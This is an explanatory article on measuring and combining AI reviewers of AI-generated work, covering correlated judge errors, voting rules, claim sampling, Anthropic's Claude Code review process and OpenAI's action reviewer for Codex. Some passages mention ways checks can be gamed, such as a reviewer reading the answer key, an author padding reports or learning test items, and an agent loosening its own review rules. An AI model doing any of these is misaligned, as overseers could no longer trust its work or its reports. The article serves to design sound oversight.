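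A reviewer with tools may find the answer key. In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 ran in a program that could read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. GPT-5.4 didn't mention the answer key in any of its findings, but it could still have read it. The key should be stored where the reviewer can't reach it. Ghanem also recommends keeping test items secret and replacing them regularly, because anyone who learns them can optimise against them.

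### When to repeat the test

Ghanem recommends repeating the measurement whenever the author or the reviewer gets a new model, developer or round of fine-tuning. If the author changes, the team has to collect new errors, because the old ones no longer represent what the author gets wrong. A better author will make fewer errors, so collecting enough of them for the new test will take more work.

If only the reviewer changes, the team can reuse the same items and compare the verdicts one by one. Suppose the old reviewer missed 36 of the author's 80 errors and the new one misses 46. The new reviewer misses 12 errors that the old one caught and catches only two that the old one missed. If the reviewers were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would happen only about 1.3% of the time, whereas the same totals from two separate samples could easily differ by chance. This paired calculation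 is *McNemar's test*, which Taşaltı and colleagues used to compare their edits.

Changes to the prompt, tools or settings can matter as much as a new model. Farrag ran out of credit partway through the study and had to collect 967 of one model's answers through a different program, with different settings. Only ten of those were on audited items, and Farrag recorded how each answer was collected, so readers can judge the effect. A team should likewise record the model version, prompt, settings and date of each review.

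A developer can also update a model without changing its name, so it makes sense to rerun a small fixed set of items every month. The team should repeat the full test if the verdicts on that set change, or if it has used the reviewer's verdicts to train the author or choose between its versions.

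## Combining reviews and deciding whether to accept

A team with several reviewers needs a rule for turning their verdicts into one decision. Extra reviewers usually add less than the team expects, because reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

### The effective number of reviewers

If reviewers' errors are unrelated, averaging their scores cancels some of the errors out. The average of k scores then has 1/k of the variance of a single score. If each pair of reviewers' errors has correlation r, the variance is 1 + (k − 1)r times larger than that. The *effective number of reviewers* is the number of independent reviewers whose average would be equally precise:

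effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

The effective number is k when r is 0 and 1 when r is 1. It can't exceed 1 ÷ r, however many reviewers the team adds.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the effective number of judges was 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Five judges already gave 1.96, and at that correlation, adding more similar judges could not raise the effective number above about 2.6.

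All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of those. A majority vote was right on 72.0% of all items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar datasets, the best judge was more accurate than the panel, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors, even when they could use the correct answers.

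The task may make these judges look worse than they would on clearer work. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some answers counted as errors are defensible readings. About half of the wrong answers on the 51 items came from judges seeing a contradiction where most people didn't, which could reflect a shared habit in how the judges use the word "contradiction". But the effective number was also 2.0 on a different task, where judges picked the better of two answers.

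A similar problem arises when one checker grades many answers. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) studied a common training method in which a model answers each question eight times and learns from how the grades compare. The grading errors had a correlation of 0.530, so eight graded answers were worth about 1.70 independent ones. For example, a checker that can't read the way a model writes fractions may reject all eight answers even if they are correct. Some of the correlation may reflect hard questions. Adding more judges of the usual kind wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the eight answers resemble each other.

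### Three voting rules

The effective number doesn't determine how a panel should vote. Suppose three reviewers each miss 30% of wrong work and reject 10% of correct work, and the author produces 800 correct pieces and 200 wrong ones. Thirty of the wrong pieces contain an error that all three reviewers miss, and each reviewer independently misses another 30 of the remaining 170. Thirty-two of the correct pieces look wrong to all three, and each reviewer independently rejects another 48 of the remaining 768. The correlation between two reviewers' errors is then about 0.4 on both correct and wrong work, close to the figure for the nine judges.

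| Rule | Wrong work passed if errors were independent | Wrong work passed with shared errors | Correct work rejected if errors were independent | Correct work rejected with shared errors | Confidence after an acceptance, with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 92.3% |
| Any objection blocks | 2.7% | 15.5% | 27.1% | 20.9% | 95.3% |
| Majority | 21.6% | 22.0% | 2.8% | 5.1% | 94.5% |
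| All must object | 65.7% | 52.5% | 0.1% | 4.0% | 88.0% |

Shared errors most weaken the strictest rule, under which any objection blocks the work. A team using this rule and assuming independent errors would expect one in 109 accepted pieces to be wrong, but the real figure is about one in 21. Majority voting lets through almost the same share of wrong work whether or not errors are shared, but its advantage in false alarms shrinks when they are.

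Switching from majority rule to "any objection blocks" stops 13 more wrong pieces but rejects about 127 more correct ones. This is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong piece does at least roughly ten times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. The strict rule makes more sense when someone can easily check an objection, because the objection can then lead to a closer look instead of outright rejection. "All must object" is hard to justify for certifying work, because it amounts to trying reviewers until one approves.

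Adding reviewers of the same kind can make the strict rule worse. With nine reviewers, the 30 shared errors still get through, but the panel rejects 46% of correct work. Accepted work is then correct 93.5% of the time, less often than with three reviewers. Requiring only a majority of the nine raises this to 96.0%, but it can't go much higher because the same 30 errors still get through.

### When extra judges weaken an acceptance

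Majority voting amplifies whatever most judges already tend to do. If a wrong answer fools a randomly chosen judge 30% of the time, it will fool a majority of nine such judges about 10% of the time. But if it fools each judge 70% of the time, it will fool the majority about 90% of the time.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the condition under which this makes an acceptance less reliable. Going from one judge to a majority of k does so if

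wrong work accepted by k ÷ wrong work accepted by one > correct work accepted by k ÷ correct work accepted by one

A larger panel may accept both correct and wrong work at higher rates. If the rate for wrong work rises by a larger proportion, the panel's approval is weaker evidence that the work is correct.

This happened when eight AI judges graded answers to MATH-500 mathematics problems. Replacing one randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine calls raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If the author were right 80% of the time, an acceptance would raise confidence in an answer to 88.0% with one call and 87.7% with nine.

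That loss is tiny, and when Iyengar examined the problems separately, the average effect was about zero. This suggests that eight of the nine calls added nothing. Extra calls did help on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where they cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct ones by 7%. A team can find out whether extra calls help in its case by running its judges on a small set of work with known answers.

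### When the reviewer checks only part of the work

A long report may contain 80 factual claims, of which a reviewer has time to check five. If a work with n claims contains f false ones, and the reviewer picks b claims at random and recognises every false one, the chance that the work passes is

C(n − f, b) ÷ C(n, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n. With two false claims among ten and five checked, this is 56 ÷ 252, or 22%. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) combines this formula with Bayes' rule to work out how far a pass supports the whole work.

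The table assumes that 80% of reports have no false claims, that the others have two each, and that the reviewer never rejects a true claim. The last column also assumes that the reviewer misses 30% of the false claims it examines.

| Claims in the report | Chance that a faulty report passes five checks | Confidence after a pass | Same, with a 30% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 95% | 91% |
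| 20 | 55% | 88% | 86% |
| 40 | 76% | 84% | 83% |
| 80 | 88% | 82% | 81% |

For the longest report, five successful checks add only two percentage points. Padding a report with true claims therefore makes it more likely to pass and makes a pass weaker evidence that the work is sound. Bańka and Chudziak start from even odds that the work is sound. In their experiment, confidence after a pass fell from 82.0% with ten claims to 53.2% with 80. To keep it at 80%, a reviewer would have to check five of the ten claims but 40 of the 80.

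Longer reports usually contain more false claims, which makes faulty reports easier to catch. When a fifth of the claims in a faulty work were false, confidence after a pass fell much less, from about 82% to 76%. But the calculation leaves out that a report with 80 claims is less likely to be free of errors to begin with.

How much confidence is enough depends on the stakes. If accepting good work gains V and accepting bad work loses L, accepting is better than doing nothing when confidence is at least

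L ÷ (V + L)

If the harm from accepting a bad report is nine times the benefit from accepting a good one, the threshold for acceptance is 90%. In the table, five perfect checks are enough to reach that threshold for a report with ten claims but not for one with 20. The report with 80 claims would need 27 checks.

These figures hold only if the reviewer chooses claims at random. If the author knows which claims the reviewer will check, or the reviewer picks the easiest, a pass is only weak evidence about the rest. A reviewer who wants to be sure of the most important claims can check all of them and then a random sample of the others. Either way, the verdict should list the claims the reviewer checked, because a reader can rely on those much more than on the work as a whole.

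### How Anthropic reviews Claude Code

Anthropic says that Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes how the team reviews that code.

| Stage | What happens | What can stop the change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull request | Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter (a program that flags suspicious code); a second agent reviews the change in a fresh session | Problems found at this stage |
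| Required checks | Programs test the change on several platforms and check that it builds | Any failure |
| Code review | Agents look for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on each finding | An open finding |
| Security review | A separate review looks for security problems | An open finding |
| Approval | A classifier decides whether no person, one person or two people must approve | A person, where the change needs one |
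| Merge queue | The checks run again with the change applied to the latest code | A failed check |
| Release | Employees use the change first, then a growing share of customers | The author or on-call staff, who can switch it off or reverse it |

The agents vote on findings rather than on whether to accept the change. Any one agent can report a bug, and the vote removes findings that the voters reject. This should reduce false alarms, but it can't recover a bug that no agent reported. If the first group finds 80% of serious bugs and the voters uphold 90% of those findings, 72% of serious bugs are still reported after the vote. Voters that share the author's misreading may also reject a correct finding.

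From June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that the team had to reverse fell by more than 40%. These are good signs, but the team compared two periods without a control group, and its developers and models may have changed. If the number of changes doubled and the reversal rate fell by 40%, the team would still reverse 20% more changes in total. Errors that nobody noticed don't appear in either figure.

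The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who can be the author, without increasing reversals or incidents. Many changes may therefore reach customers without independent human review. This may be reasonable where the requirement is right and the tests are good.

Anthropic has also turned parts of this process into a product, Claude Ship. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes one of its commands, which opens a pull request, reviews it and fixes the findings that Claude judges valid. Because the model on the author's side decides which findings are valid, a team should keep the original findings where someone else can read them. The team's own rules still determine whether a change can merge. The command also won't commit changes to files that set rules for the agents or the review, which makes it harder for an agent to loosen its own review.

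### A second model's findings

*Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that every reviewer described in Anthropic's article is Claude, and that the article never mentions another model. Paddo, a developer, has Claude review each change and then often asks a model from OpenAI, Google or xAI to review it too. The logs from 20 September to 27 October contain 51 of these second reviews. In 29 of them, the other model found at least one serious bug that Claude accepted as real on a second look. Two outside models separately found one of these bugs, which made the software count a refund twice after a payment timed out.

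The bugs are useful examples of what a Claude review can miss, but the 29 out of 51 is weak evidence that a different model was the reason for finding them:

- There was no comparison with a second review by Claude. Another session of the same model might have found some of the same bugs, and Song's experiment suggests that a stronger reviewer can explain much of the gain from a mixed pair.
- The 51 reviews don't cover 51 separate changes. The 44 serious bugs came from about ten changes, and one large change accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews.
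- The code sometimes changed between the two reviews, so some of the bugs may not have existed when Claude first looked.
- Claude reviewed at medium effort, and a higher setting might have found more.
- Claude also decided which findings were real, and a small model extracted the counts, which the developer only spot-checked.

Claude judged about one in four of the second model's findings to be wrong. A fairer test would give a new Claude session and the second model the same frozen copy of each change, with the same time and tools. A person who didn't know which model had written each finding would then judge them all.

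The same blog post reports a more controlled result. One Claude model failed the same two tests in all four attempts at a code change, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. Because tests decided the outcome, this is better evidence that a model can repeat its own mistakes. But on another change, no model from any company succeeded.

### Which check to add next

If work must pass every check and the checks don't affect each other, their order doesn't change which errors escape. Order does change the total effort, since checks that take little effort can remove broken work before a more thorough reviewer spends time on it. Which check to add matters more than the order, and it should depend on the errors that the existing checks miss.

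In the voting example, 31 wrong pieces pass all three reviewers. A fourth reviewer of the same kind would stop fewer than one of them and reject 40 more correct pieces. A test that caught half of the shared errors would stop about 15 of the 31.

Mechanical checks usually come after the specification is written. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends starting with end-to-end tests, which run a whole task as a user would, such as buying something and reaching the confirmation page. Property tests check a rule that must always hold by generating thousands of inputs that might break it. Differential tests are especially useful when a new system should behave the same way as the one it replaces.

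Generated inputs avoid the author's bias about which cases matter, but they won't reveal its misreading of the rule if it also writes the property being tested. If the shop's owner writes the property "no order of $50 or more pays for shipping", a generated order of exactly $50 will expose the agent's mistake. But if the agent writes the property as "more than $50", thousands of generated orders will pass without exposing it.

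After these tests, a fresh-session review takes little effort and can find problems that no test covers. If the author's errors still get through, a reviewer with different training is worth adding, provided it catches enough of them in a trial. A team should also sample accepted work from the start to see which errors remain and which check would catch them.

### When to send work to a person

High stakes are the most important reason to send work to a person. If a bad change could do 99 times as much harm as a good one does good, the threshold for accepting it is 99%, and none of the voting rules in the example reaches that. Anthropic's process always requires a person to approve changes to certain parts of the code, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. According to paddo, these parts include billing and the program that installs updates. Work should also go to a person when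 the specification has two reasonable readings, or when an important claim depends on evidence that no reviewer could see.

Disagreement between reviewers is another good reason to have a person judge a piece, but it isn't enough. In the voting example, the three reviewers disagree on 209 of the 1,000 pieces. Even if a person judged all 209 perfectly, the 31 wrong pieces that every reviewer accepted would still get through. So a person should also read a random sample of the pieces that all three accepted.

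A team has to decide in advance what happens after a rejection. Iyengar found that when an AI agent attempted each of a set of real software problems only once, filtering its fixes through an AI reviewer lowered the share solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the reviewer rejected correct fixes and there was no second attempt to replace them. Repeated attempts need a limit too. According to paddo, one of Anthropic's changes went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and the reviewer now stops after three and asks the author to rethink. It makes sense to involve a person at that point, since the author and reviewer may be arguing about a requirement that neither can settle.

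Asking people for approval too often is also risky. OpenAI's Codex normally has to ask before it acts outside a restricted area of the computer, and some users tire of the requests and turn the restrictions off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a reviewer that judges Codex's actions rather than its finished work. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 would have needed a person's approval. The reviewer approved 713 of these and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

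The 99% approval rate doesn't show how many dangerous actions the reviewer missed. OpenAI tested the reviewer separately on dangerous actions before using it internally, and a team that copies the arrangement would need to test its own reviewer the same way.
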